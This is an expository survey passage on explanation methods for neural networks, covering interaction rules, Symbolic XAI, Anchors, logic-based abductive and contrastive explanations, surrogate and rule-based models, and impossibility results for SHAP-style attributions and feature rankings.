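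The noise step matters most for large combinations (a point also made in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, 2026). Chen and colleagues proved that if each score has independent noise with variance σ², the weight of a k-feature combination has variance 2ᵏσ². The weight of a ten-feature combination is a signed sum of 1,024 scores, so its noise has a standard deviation 32 times that of a single score. Chen and colleagues let the procedure set aside up to 2% of the difference between the scores of the full input and the fully masked one, while Li and Zhang suggested 5%.

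The method has changed little since then. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) uses the same split and the same sum of absolute weights. Zhang and colleagues state the problem more directly as finding the weights with the smallest total that still match every score within a fixed tolerance.

The number of rules also depends on the baseline. Ren and colleagues adjusted the baseline values within a small range to get fewer large weights. A short list of rules may therefore result partly from the settings and partly from the network.

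### What it costs

The number of masked inputs doubles with every added feature and passes a million at twenty features, so researchers have to work with few features or group many small ones. For example, a 3D shape in one common dataset has about 2,500 points. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) grouped each shape's points into eight to ten parts, such as a motorbike's front wheel and seat.

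Zhang and colleagues divided each image into 25 blocks and selected the ten with the strongest average activity in an early layer of the network. They masked these blocks by overwriting that layer's values rather than the pixels, and always left the other 15 visible. The rules therefore describe what the ten blocks add to the rest of the image, but not how the other 15 interact. To cover all 25 blocks in another analysis, they merged neighbouring blocks into 13 features, because 25 features would have required more than 33 million runs of the network per image.

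For language models, they picked meaningful words and phrases from each prompt by hand. This keeps the rules readable, but some of the meaning in a rule such as "these two phrases together" comes from the person who chose the phrases. A network might depend on half a phrase or on punctuation, and no rule about the chosen phrases could show that.

### The claim about inference patterns

Zhang's group has used increasingly general names for these combinations. In 2021, Ren and colleagues called them "causal patterns", by which they meant causation between a network's input and output, not causation in the world. In 2023 the group also called them "symbolic concepts". Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) preferred "primitive inference patterns" in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, a term Zhang and colleagues still use. They claim that a network encodes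 these patterns and uses them for inference.

The group cites matching, sparsity and transfer between samples to support this claim. Matching alone cannot support it, because every function has weights that reproduce its outputs exactly.

Sparsity means that only a few weights are large. The arithmetic does not guarantee this, because a table of 1,024 random scores would normally need about as many rules. Trained networks need far fewer:

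- Ren and colleagues found that 10 to 100 combinations were enough for most of the networks they tested.
- Zhang and colleagues found averages of between 10.2 and 79.1 large weights per input, depending on the model. For the image and language models, the number of possible weights was 2,048.
- Lou and colleagues report 50 to 150 per prompt for language models.

Ren, Gao and colleagues also proved that the number must be small under certain conditions on how the model responds to masking. Sparsity therefore reflects how trained networks behave, and not only the optimisation used to find it. But "a few" is perhaps too generous a description, because one hundred rules for 1,024 scores is a compression of about ten to one, and a list of a hundred signed weights is hard to read.

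To test whether rules transfer between inputs, Zhang and colleagues took 50 photographs of faces with glasses and divided each face into nine parts, such as the nose and the left eye. They collected the 100 rules that occurred most often across the photographs. On average, these rules made up 83.0% of the large weights in a single photograph. For 100 motorbike shapes with nine parts each, the figure was 68.7%. Both figures are high, since nine parts allow about a thousand AND and OR rules. But only 90 of those rules involve just one or two parts, so a list of 100 could include them all, and some of the overlap may come from these simplest rules alone.

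The simplest rules are also the most consistent between networks. Zhang and colleagues trained two image classifiers with the same architecture on separate halves of a dataset. More than 70% of the total weight of single-feature rules in one classifier was in rules shared with the other, but for positive or negative rules with six features the proportion could be as low as about a third. In a related result, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* that networks mainly had rules with few features while they were learning normally, and added rules with a medium number of features once they began to overfit, fitting their training examples better than new ones.

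Li and Zhang wrote in their study of symbolic concepts that an interaction might be "just a mathematical transformation" of the outputs, with no concept behind it. If so, they reasoned, large weights from one sample would probably not reappear in another. They also expected a real concept to push the model towards the same category each time. In all five motorbike examples they show, the combination of light, front wheel and middle frame raised the "motorbike" score.

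This reasoning seems too quick, because transfer does not show that the network computes the rules. The weights are a transformation of the network's outputs, so they preserve any regularities in those outputs. If a network responds similarly to two motorbikes, the weights will be similar too, however the network computes its outputs. Transfer is still good evidence that the rules describe stable behaviour rather than accidents of one input.

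The first section described two programs, one with stored phrases and one with a switch. Two AND weights, −2 and +3, reproduce the outputs of both programs exactly, so the explanation is exact and short. But neither program has a step that adds 3, and the +3 appears only because the method describes their behaviour as a sum.

Zhang and colleagues are more cautious near the end of their 2026 paper, where they say that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible representation of a network's inference patterns, and that their work "simply projects" the true patterns onto the space of interactions. On this reading, the rules summarise the network's behaviour in a chosen vocabulary. The evidence supports this much better than the claim that the rules are the network's primitives.

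### Symbolic XAI: asking about logical formulas

Schnake and colleagues use a similar decomposition but do not expect people to read the whole list. Their method, Symbolic XAI, first assigns a number μ(L) to every subset L of the features. These numbers add up to the prediction and can be computed in two ways.

The simpler way uses the AND interactions, so μ(L) = I(L). The other way uses an extended version of layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the output score backwards through the layers. The extended version tracks the sequences of features that the score passes through, and μ(L) is the total for the sequences that contain exactly the features in L. These values depend on the network's internal connections, so two networks with the same outputs can have different values.

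The user then asks about a logical formula, which Schnake and colleagues call a query. Its relevance is the sum of μ(L) over all the subsets L for which the formula is true. For the invented model, with interactions of 0, −2 and +3, this gives:

| Formula | Numbers that count | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| "not" AND "bad" | +3 | +3 |
| "not" AND NOT "bad" | 0 | 0 |
| "bad" AND NOT "not" | −2 | −2 |
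| "not" | 0, +3 | +3 |
| NOT "not" | −2 | −2 |

In the table, the relevance of NOT "not" is the model's score with "not" deleted, and the relevance of "not" is how much deleting it lowers the score. If each μ(L) is first weighted by 1/|L|, the relevance of a single word is its Shapley value.

In the first section's explanation of "That was not bad", the rule "bad" AND NOT "not" had a low value. Its meaning depends on the decomposition. If the value comes from masking, the model hardly reacts to "bad" when "not" is masked. If it comes from propagation, little of the full sentence's score passes through "bad" without also passing through "not", but this does not show how the model would score "That was bad".

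### Why they want NOT, and what it adds

Schnake and colleagues criticise explanations that use only AND and OR because these two connectives are not functionally complete. For example, no combination of them can express that "bad" is present while "not" is absent. AND and NOT together can express every logical relationship between features.

This is correct for formulas that are either true or false. But the rules of Zhang's group are terms in a sum, and a sum can subtract. Suppose that a rule adds w to the score if "bad" is present and "not" is absent. With a and b equal to 1 when "not" and "bad" are present, and 0 otherwise, the rule contributes

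w · b · (1 − a) = w · b − w · ab

which is a weight of w on "bad" and −w on the pair. The minus sign does the work of NOT. The matching property shows that this is always possible, since signed AND weights can reproduce any table of scores, and therefore any function of which features are present and which are absent.

Adding NOT doesn't let the weighted sum represent anything new, but it makes explanations easier to read. In AND weights, the invented model is "−2 for 'bad', +3 for the pair". With NOT, it becomes "−2 for 'bad' without 'not', +1 for both", which are the scores a reader would see on running the model. Similarly, a query in Symbolic XAI contains no information beyond the numbers μ(L), because it is a sum of some of them. It is useful because it picks out the sum that answers a particular question.

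The choice of formula can affect how well the results agree with human judgments. Schnake and colleagues compared their results with human ratings of phrases from film reviews. In one dataset, raters had judged each phrase without seeing the rest of the sentence, and the formula "this phrase AND NOT the rest" agreed better with their ratings. In another, people had marked passages after reading the whole review, and the formula for the phrase in its full context agreed better.

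If the user has no question in mind, the method can search for a formula. It measures how well each candidate's truth or falsity across the subsets correlates with the numbers μ(L), and picks the candidate with the highest correlation. There are too many formulas and subsets to try them all, so Schnake and colleagues calculate μ(L) only for subsets of up to four features. For a 20-word sentence, that means about 6,200 subsets instead of more than a million. Their searches on text also allow at most two ANDs per formula.

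They tried the search on 36 sentences of the form "A but B", in which the two halves have opposite sentiments and the second half decides the label. For "Strange it is, but delightfully so", the best formula was "delightfully" AND NOT "strange it is". Across the sentences, 83.9% of the best formulas required words from the second half to be present, and 93.5% required words from the first half to be absent. This suggested that the first half was unnecessary for the model's predictions, so they deleted it from 410 such sentences. Accuracy fell only from 84.63% to 84.39%.

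This is better evidence than a close match on the inputs used to build the explanation, because a prediction based on the formulas from 36 sentences held for several hundred. But it is still only evidence about outputs, and accuracy can stay the same even if some individual predictions change. The model may well process the first half in detail before the second half outweighs it.

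## How if-then rules state the conditions that fix a prediction

An if-then rule, unlike a weighted AND or OR term, fixes the prediction by itself. How strictly it does so depends on the method. Some methods test the rule on samples, some prove it, and others extract it from a second model.

In the earlier example of an invented sentiment model, only one of the four versions of the review, "not bad", scores above 0 and counts as "positive".

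### Anchors: rules tested on samples

Ribeiro and colleagues designed Anchors to find a short rule that almost always holds among altered copies of an input. For an input x and a rule A that x satisfies, they define two quantities:

- prec(A) is the probability that f(z) = f(x) for a random copy z that satisfies A.
- cov(A) is the probability that a random copy z satisfies A.

Here f is the predicted class. Precision is how often the prediction stays the same when the rule applies, and coverage is how often the rule applies.

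The copies come from a sampling distribution D, the procedure for altering the input. Suppose D masks each word of "not bad" independently half the time, so all four versions of the review are equally likely. The table gives the results for the original model and for the additive model with the same Shapley values.

| Rule | Precision, original model | Precision, additive model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
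| no condition | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| "not" | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| "bad" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| "not" AND "bad" | 100% | 100% | 25% |

With the usual threshold of 95%, the anchor for the original model is "not" AND "bad". For the additive model it is "not" alone, because adding "bad" would halve the coverage without making the rule more precise. The two models therefore have different anchors even though their Shapley values are identical.

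Real inputs have too many possible rules and copies to check them all, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every copy.
2. Make a list of candidates, each of which adds one more condition that the input meets.
3. Draw copies for the candidates and run the model on them, until one candidate is very probably the most precise (within a small tolerance).
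4. Keep drawing copies for that candidate until its precision is clearly above or below the threshold. If it is above, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

Step 3 uses a method for the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who wants to find the best slot machine with as few pulls as possible. In each round, it draws one copy for the candidate with the best average so far and one for the other candidate whose precision could still turn out highest. This simple search never calculates coverage, but short rules tend to cover more. A more thorough version carries several candidates forward and picks the valid rule with the largest coverage.

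The user gets a statement of the form P(prec(A) ≥ 0.95) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is a small chance of error from the sampling. Up to one in 20 of the altered copies that satisfy a valid anchor may therefore get a different prediction. Such exceptions seem to be common. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) found that at most 25% of the anchors for three image classifiers had no exceptions, even when the other pixels could change only slightly.

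The precision also depends on D. If D masks each word only 4% of the time, "bad" is nearly always present, and the precision of the rule "not" rises from 50% to 96%. The rule then counts as an anchor for the original model, even though that model has not changed.

The choice of replacement also matters. Alibi, a software library that includes the algorithm of Ribeiro and colleagues, offers three options for text: a symbol for an unknown word, a similar word of the same part of speech, or a word that a language model proposes. Replacing "bad" with "terrible" tests something different from replacing it with the unknown-word symbol. For tables, the algorithm fills the columns that the rule doesn't fix with values from a single row of real data, so these values are consistent with one another but may not be consistent with the fixed ones.

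Anchors can still reveal odd behaviour that a list of scores would hide. For one photograph, the anchor for a question-answering model's answer "dog" was the single word "What", and the model also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?" *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which presented an earlier version of the method, showed that a few rules sometimes cover most of a model's inputs. Two rules covered 65% of the inputs of a model that predicts income, and two others covered 81% for a model that predicts hospital readmission. Both models consisted of 400 decision trees.

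A long anchor with low coverage often means the input is close to the boundary between two classes. An empty anchor means the model gives the same answer for nearly all altered copies of the input, which typically happens when one class is much more common than the other.

In one anchor from the 2018 paper, the model predicts that a released prisoner will be re-arrested if he is male, black and unmarried, has one to five prior offences, and did not commit a crime against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair in bail decisions, because race and gender feature so prominently in its anchors. The rule is a reason for suspicion, but it gives only a sufficient condition, so it doesn't show whether a white man with the same record would get a different prediction.

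### Abductive and contrastive explanations: rules with a proof

Logic-based methods demand a rule with no exceptions. Let v be the input and c the class that the model κ predicts for it. A set X of features is sufficient if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped. The definition contains no sampling distribution and no threshold. (If the model outputs a number instead of a class, Létoffé and colleagues count the prediction as unchanged when it moves by no more than a chosen amount.)

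A contrastive explanation answers the question about the prisoner, namely what would have to be different for the prediction to change. It is a smallest possible set Y, in the sense that no feature can be dropped from it, for which

there is an input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

For "not bad", the original model has one abductive explanation, {"not", "bad"}, since neither word guarantees "positive" without the other. It has two contrastive explanations, {"not"} and {"bad"}, since masking either word changes the prediction. In the additive model, "not" guarantees "positive" by itself (the score is +1.5 without "bad" and +1 with it), so {"not"} is the only abductive explanation. It is also the only contrastive explanation.

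A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation. In the additive model, "bad" lowers the score by 0.5 and has a Shapley value of −0.5, but it is irrelevant in this technical sense because it plays no part in fixing the class.

"Every input" means every input in the space the researcher has defined. In this example the space contains only four versions of one review, so the proof doesn't cover "not terrible". Logic-based explanations don't require a sampling distribution, but the researcher still has to decide which values the features can take.

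Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. An abductive explanation must include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, because otherwise all the features of some contrastive explanation could vary and change the prediction. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that meet this requirement, and the same is true with the roles reversed. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) gives an example with a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a word letter by letter and accepts or rejects it. Among four-letter words that start with "a", the automaton accepts only those with "b" in second place and "d" or "e" at the end, so it rejects "accc".

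- There are two ways to change the result: replace letter 1 (it accepts "bccc"), or replace letters 2 and 4 (it accepts "abcd").
- There are two sufficient rules: letters 1 and 2 guarantee rejection, and so do letters 1 and 4.

Both sufficient rules contain letter 1 and one of the letters 2 and 4, as the duality requires.

Another of their automata shows that a proved rule may not describe the steps of a computation. It accepts the word "bbbbb", and reaches an accepting state after reading just the first two letters. One valid rule therefore names letters 1 and 2. But the automaton accepts every five-letter word with "b" in third place, so a shorter valid rule names only letter 3. Anyone who read the shorter rule as a description of the run would wrongly conclude that the decisive event happened at letter 3.

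### Dropping features one at a time

The standard way to find an abductive explanation starts with all the features and tries to remove each in turn. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes it for neural networks:

1. Write the network as a set of logical constraints, and fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature and ask a solver whether the constraints still guarantee the predicted class.
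3. If they do, leave the feature free for good. If they don't, fix it again.
4. Continue until every feature has had its turn. The features that are still fixed form the explanation.

In the original sentiment model, freeing "not" allows the review "bad", which scores −2, so "not" has to stay. Freeing "bad" allows "not" alone, which scores 0, so "bad" has to stay too. In the additive model, "not" has to stay but "bad" can be dropped. One pass through the features is enough because a feature needed when many others are fixed is also needed when fewer are.

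The procedure tests each feature while letting the features it has already dropped vary. Testing each feature separately and then dropping all those that passed could remove too many. For example, if a model predicts "positive" whenever it sees "good" or "great", a review with both words can lose either one without changing the prediction, but not both.

However, a different order can produce a different and sometimes longer explanation. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives a case with three features in which {x₂, x₃} and {x₁} are both abductive explanations. No feature can be dropped from {x₂, x₃}, even though it is twice as long as {x₁}.

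### What a proof costs

For neural networks, each solver query is a hard problem. Many networks consist of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Each unit that could be in either state may double the number of cases to check, so the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of these units. An image with 784 pixels can require 784 queries.

Researchers reduce the computation required by proving a weaker guarantee. In most work on images, the rule guarantees the predicted class only while each free pixel stays close to its original value, for example within 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Painting those pixels black could still change the class, whereas an abductive explanation over the whole input space would rule that out.

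Even these weaker proofs take a long time. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, report average times per image for networks that recognise handwritten digits. Their algorithm needed 21 seconds for a network with 20 non-linear units and 48 seconds for one with 100. With about 25,000 units it took ten minutes, and with about 230,000 it took 74 minutes. (For the two larger networks, they allowed the solver to leave some pixels undecided.)

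For colour photographs and the largest network, the standard procedure took more than seven hours per image and left an average of 731 of the 1,024 pixels in the rule. Every one of these pixels stayed in because the solver reached its limit of 60 seconds per question, so the procedure had not shown that any of them was needed. De Palma and colleagues therefore suggest treating undecided pixels as free in later questions and reporting them separately. With this change, the solver found a change of class for 467 pixels and left 266 undecided, in under two hours. This result is more informative, but a rule with more than 700 pixels is still hard to read as an explanation.

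Other groups simplify the network during the proof. Bassan and colleagues merge units that behave alike and track the largest error this can cause. The smaller network outputs a range guaranteed to contain the original network's output, so any rule that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the range is too wide to settle a question, they split some of the merged units. The method cut computation time by 36% to 56% on three datasets, but each traffic-sign image still took almost three hours, while Anchors needed about a second or less.

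Boumazouza and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how much each pixel could help a rival class, and let a whole group of pixels vary when their combined limits are too small to change the prediction. They then calculate tighter limits for the remaining pixels. They applied this to a small residual network, in which some connections skip layers, and report the first formal explanations for such an architecture. The search took about 32 minutes per image. Exact methods ran out of time or memory, so nobody knows how much shorter the rules could be.

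De Palma and colleagues' largest network has 17 million parameters, whereas large language models have billions. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (May 2026) reaches the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but makes a much narrower claim. Its proof covers one small circuit that closes quotation marks and holds for 1,280 listed prompts. To make the proof possible, the researchers removed the network's normalisation steps after training and replaced some of its attention heads with short programs.

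A model's design can greatly reduce the computation needed for a proof. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) deals with models that add up the outputs of many small networks, each of which takes one feature as input. For these models, the number of questions needed for a proof grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. For networks in general, according to the paper, such questions "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models".

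### One prediction, many rules

A successful proof gives one sufficient rule, but there may be many others. Suppose that a model approves an application when at least ten of 20 requirements are met, and an applicant meets all 20. Any ten requirements then form an abductive explanation, so there are 184,756 of them. Each is correct and none can be shortened. An applicant who sees only one might conclude that the other ten requirements played no role.

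*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) describes a smaller case, a model that adds the outputs of three decision trees and predicts an income below $50,000 if the sum is negative. For a separated salesman with a bachelor's degree who works no more than 40 hours a week, the sum is −0.4073. With only his education and working hours fixed, the highest possible sum is −0.0010, so these two features are sufficient for the prediction. His education and marital status are also sufficient, and these two pairs are the only abductive explanations. The deletion procedure finds the first pair if it tries to free his marital status before his hours, and the second if it tries his hours first.

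Showing the shortest rule is an obvious answer, but here both have two features. Yu and colleagues propose to score each feature by the share of abductive explanations that contain it. Education gets 1, hours and marital status get ½ each, and everything else gets 0. (LIME and SHAP both gave a non-zero score to the man's family relationship, which is in neither rule.)

These scores again do not show which features appear together in a rule. If the rules for one prediction are {a, b} and {c, d}, and the rules for another are {a, c} and {b, d}, every feature gets ½ in both cases. The scores also take a lot of computation, because they require the complete list of rules. Yu and colleagues use the duality between rules and contrastive explanations to find the rules one by one, and they estimate the scores from the rules found before time runs out. Even deciding whether a feature's score is above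 zero can be harder than checking a rule, because it requires searching through sets of features, each of which needs its own proof.

Proved rules also tend to be longer than sampled ones. Yu and colleagues point out that a solver has to consider every combination of values, including those that never occur in practice. If the prediction changes for a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, the rule needs another condition to exclude that case. Anchors would probably never sample such a person. A proved rule can therefore be longer than necessary, but sampling can miss rare cases that do occur and leave a rule too short.

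### Rules from a surrogate

Collecting a model's outputs on many inputs and fitting a decision tree or a set of rules to them takes much less computation. The fitted model is called a surrogate, and Craven and Shavlik's tree from 1995 was an early example. A surrogate can cover all inputs, and a researcher can measure how often it agrees with the original model. But this agreement is an average, so the surrogate may still differ from the model on any particular input. Ribeiro and colleagues object that users may draw wrong conclusions because they can't tell where the surrogate is accurate.

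A guarantee proved for a surrogate does not necessarily hold for the original model, as Boumazouza and colleagues note. For the invented sentiment model, a simple surrogate predicts "positive" if "not" is present and "not positive" otherwise. It agrees with the model on three of the four versions of the review. The word "not" is provably sufficient for "positive" in the surrogate but not in the model, which gives a score of 0 to the review containing only "not". The merged networks of Bassan and colleagues avoid this problem only because their output ranges always contain the original network's output.

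### Models built to use rules

Some researchers change the model so that rules are easier to extract. In *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (2021), Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues train a network on concepts that people can name, such as "nose" or "person", and penalise it during training for relying on many of them. For each example, they then list which of the remaining concepts are present and what the network predicts. They turn each row with a positive prediction into an AND of present or absent concepts, and join the rows with OR. The formula "(person AND nose) OR (NOT person AND nose)", for instance, shortens to "nose". Since the list comes from actual examples, some combinations may be missing. Barbiero and colleagues stress that their approach constrains both the architecture and the training, so it is not just post hoc.

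SELOR goes further by making the model predict through a rule. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning*, take a deep network and remove its last layer, which would normally turn its internal representation of the input into a class. In its place they train a generator that picks a rule the input satisfies, such as "'awesome' occurs at least twice". A second component then predicts the class from the rule alone:

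p(y | x) = Σ p(y | α) · p(α | x)

where y is a class, x the input, and the sum runs over possible rules α. In practice the system uses a single rule for each prediction. The value of p(y | α) comes from the training data. If 90% of the reviews with at least two occurrences of "awesome" have the label "positive", the rule has a confidence of about 0.9. A correction makes rare rules less confident:

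p(y | α) = (p̂ · n + β) / (n + K · β)

Here n is the number of training examples that satisfy the rule, p̂ is the share of them with label y, K is the number of classes, and β is a number the system learns. With two classes and β = 1, nine positive reviews out of ten give a confidence of 0.83, and 900 out of 1,000 give 0.90. A small neural network estimates n and p̂, so the system doesn't have to count examples for every possible rule.

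The rule is a step in SELOR's computation, unlike an anchor or an abductive explanation. But this is a different model from the one Lee and colleagues started with. The original network went from its internal representation to a class without a rule in between, and it may give different answers or reach the same ones differently. Someone who needs to know why a bank's existing model refused a loan last year can't find out by building a new model that uses rules, even one that is just as accurate.

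SELOR's rules also explain only part of how SELOR makes a prediction. A deep network still chooses the rule, and nothing in the design prevents it from, in effect, selecting a class first and then a rule that predicts it. The rule is not a sufficient condition in the sense of an abductive explanation, because another review with two occurrences of "awesome" may get a different rule and a different prediction.

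## What the mathematics proves about both

People usually want to know more than an explanation states. An applicant told that credit score contributed +0.3 wants to know whether a higher score would help, and a developer shown a short list of rules wants to know whether the network works by those rules. Several theorems help determine which of these answers can safely be inferred from an explanation.

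### From an attribution to a nearby input

Suppose two lending models use only the applicant's credit score. Both output 0.5 at the applicant's score of 700 and 0.2 at the baseline score of 600. Near 700, the first model's output rises with the credit score, while the second's falls. Completeness requires the same attribution for both, 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3, so the applicant cannot learn from it whether a slightly higher score would raise or lower the output.

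Bilodeau and colleagues proved that every method with completeness and linearity has this problem, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They set it up as a statistical test. A user has two hypotheses about how the output responds to one feature near the input, looks at the attribution, and picks one. The test's sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second behaviour when the model has it, and its specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the model has the first. Both figures refer to the worst case among the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem is that

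specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for every test that uses only the attribution. Someone who ignores the model and flips a coin gets 50% for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the baseline sometimes takes values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, as a black image or a typical applicant normally does. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and their attributions do reveal how the output responds.

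The proof generalises the credit example:

1. Choose any behaviour near the input and any number φ.
2. Take a model that follows this behaviour and depends on one feature only. By linearity and completeness, the feature's attribution is f(x) minus the model's average output over the baseline.
3. Bend the model outside the neighbourhood until that average equals f(x) − φ. The attribution is now φ, and nothing near the input has changed.
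4. Do the same for a second behaviour with the same φ. The two models now have the same attribution and behave differently exactly where the user wants to know.

This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training might never produce such pairs of models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. They used each method's attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They checked these predictions by varying the feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction and running the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

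A plain gradient can beat methods designed to improve on it when the questions are local, as they were here. The gradient depends only on the model's behaviour at the input, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients also depend on its behaviour between the input and a distant baseline. A gradient is always accurate for a small enough change, but nobody can tell from the gradient how small the change has to be.

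Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. To find out whether it reacts to a feature, draw n random values near the current one, run the model on each, and see whether the output changes. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, this test never gives a false alarm. Its probability of detecting a change of size ε within a distance δ is, in the worst case,

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

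With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a probability of 92%. For ten features that may act together, such as the pixels of a watermark, the same question takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Running the model is therefore an excellent substitute for an attribution when the question concerns one feature, but it takes many more runs when the question concerns a combination.

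### What one explanation rules out

The theorem about completeness and linearity does not apply to if-then rules, because they do not distribute a total among features. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that covers both kinds of explanation. It compares all the models in some class that give the same prediction for one input with the subset that also has the same explanation for it. The explanation is uninformative if the subset can produce every pattern of predictions that the full set can on random samples of other inputs, for any finite sample size.

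By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. An input's SHAP scores depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the original. A deep tree can put each sampled input in its own small box, away from those shared values, and assign any output to each box. Its outputs elsewhere can offset these, which keeps the average, and hence the SHAP scores, unchanged. A tree of depth at most K has no more than 2ᴷ boxes, too few to separate every input in a large enough sample, so SHAP becomes informative.

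The negative result holds even for models that add up a separate function of each feature. For these models, a feature's SHAP score equals its own term minus that term's average, which is as good as an attribution can get. But if the income term is an unrestricted tree and is 0.2 above its average at $40,000, it could still have any value at $41,000.

Anchors are also uninformative for unlimited trees if their precision is below 100%, because the exceptions could be anywhere. An anchor with 100% precision stays informative because it fixes the class throughout a region. This is an argument for proving rules instead of sampling them. The same reasoning applies to abductive explanations if the features have a limited number of values, such as words that are either present or absent in a review. But a rule that fixes a temperature at exactly 21.37 degrees may never apply to another case.

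The definition uses "uninformative" more broadly than most people would. If an anchor has 99% precision, a random case that satisfies it has a 99% chance of getting the predicted class, but the anchor still counts as uninformative because a given sample might consist entirely of exceptions. The theorem is about what a reader can conclude with certainty, and Günther and colleagues accept that this may matter little for debugging. In legal or safety-critical settings, they want explanations to come with extra information, such as how stable the model's outputs are around the input.

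### Rankings that change with retraining

A different impossibility concerns lists of a model's most important features overall, usually based on the average size of each feature's SHAP scores. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider features that are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with one another. They would like a ranking to have three properties:

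- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever that feature has the higher importance in the model.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, without ties. (This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.)

Suppose income matters more than debt after one training run, and debt matters more than income after another. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, and a stable ranking has to put the same feature first for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore unfaithful to one of the models.

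The proof is short because the premise contains most of the conclusion. If two models really do differ, no single ranking can describe both. To find out how often retraining on the same data reverses the order, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 decision-tree ensembles on each, changing only the random seed. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of correlated features changed places in more than 10% of the models. By this measure, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

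Among the datasets with 20 or more features, 93% were unstable, compared with 35% of the smaller ones. Some of this difference probably comes from the counting rule, because a single unstable pair of features makes a dataset count as unstable, and a dataset with 100 features has 4,950 pairs. Correlation alone doesn't cause a reversal. In data on 32,581 loans, the applicant's age and the length of the credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and always ranked higher. In a breast cancer dataset, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped 48% of the time.

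The proposed mechanism is that these ensembles add trees one after another, so when the first tree uses one of two similar features, it captures most of the signal they share and leaves little for later trees to gain from the other. For a correlation of ρ, a simplified calculation predicts that the feature used first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other. The calculation gets the direction of the effect right but overestimates its size. At ρ = 0.9 it predicts a ratio of 5.3, but the measured ratios in how often the trees used each feature were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

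In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and several correlated kinds of income, 43.2% of the rejected applicants had a different top reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models a lender used. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the importance scores over many retrained models and reporting ties. But the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, not the particular model that rejected an applicant. The researchers stress that SHAP correctly calculates Shapley values for each model. Their result is a reason not to treat one model's ranking as a discovery about the data, but it leaves open whether the ranking describes that model well.

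### A feature that fixes the output and scores zero

The group around Joao Marques-Silva, a researcher in logic-based explanation, argues that SHAP can misdescribe even a single, fully known model. Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two features, where all four inputs are equally likely:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, and x₁ = 1 guarantees it whatever x₂ is. The only abductive explanation is therefore {x₁}, which makes x₁ relevant and x₂ irrelevant.

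The SHAP calculation starts from the average output, which is 0.75 if neither feature is known, 1 if only x₁ is known, 1.25 if only x₂ is known, and 1 if both are. Adding x₁ first raises the average by 0.25, and adding it after x₂ lowers it by 0.25. Adding x₂ first raises the average by 0.5, and adding it after x₁ changes nothing. Averaging the two changes for each feature gives SHAP scores of 0.25 for x₂ and 0 for x₁, even though x₁ alone fixes the output.

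*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) asked whether irrelevant features can get a non-zero score, whether relevant features can get zero, and whether both can happen in the same explanation. All three happen in this example. The group has since built continuous models with the same problem, so the problem does not depend on sudden jumps in the output.

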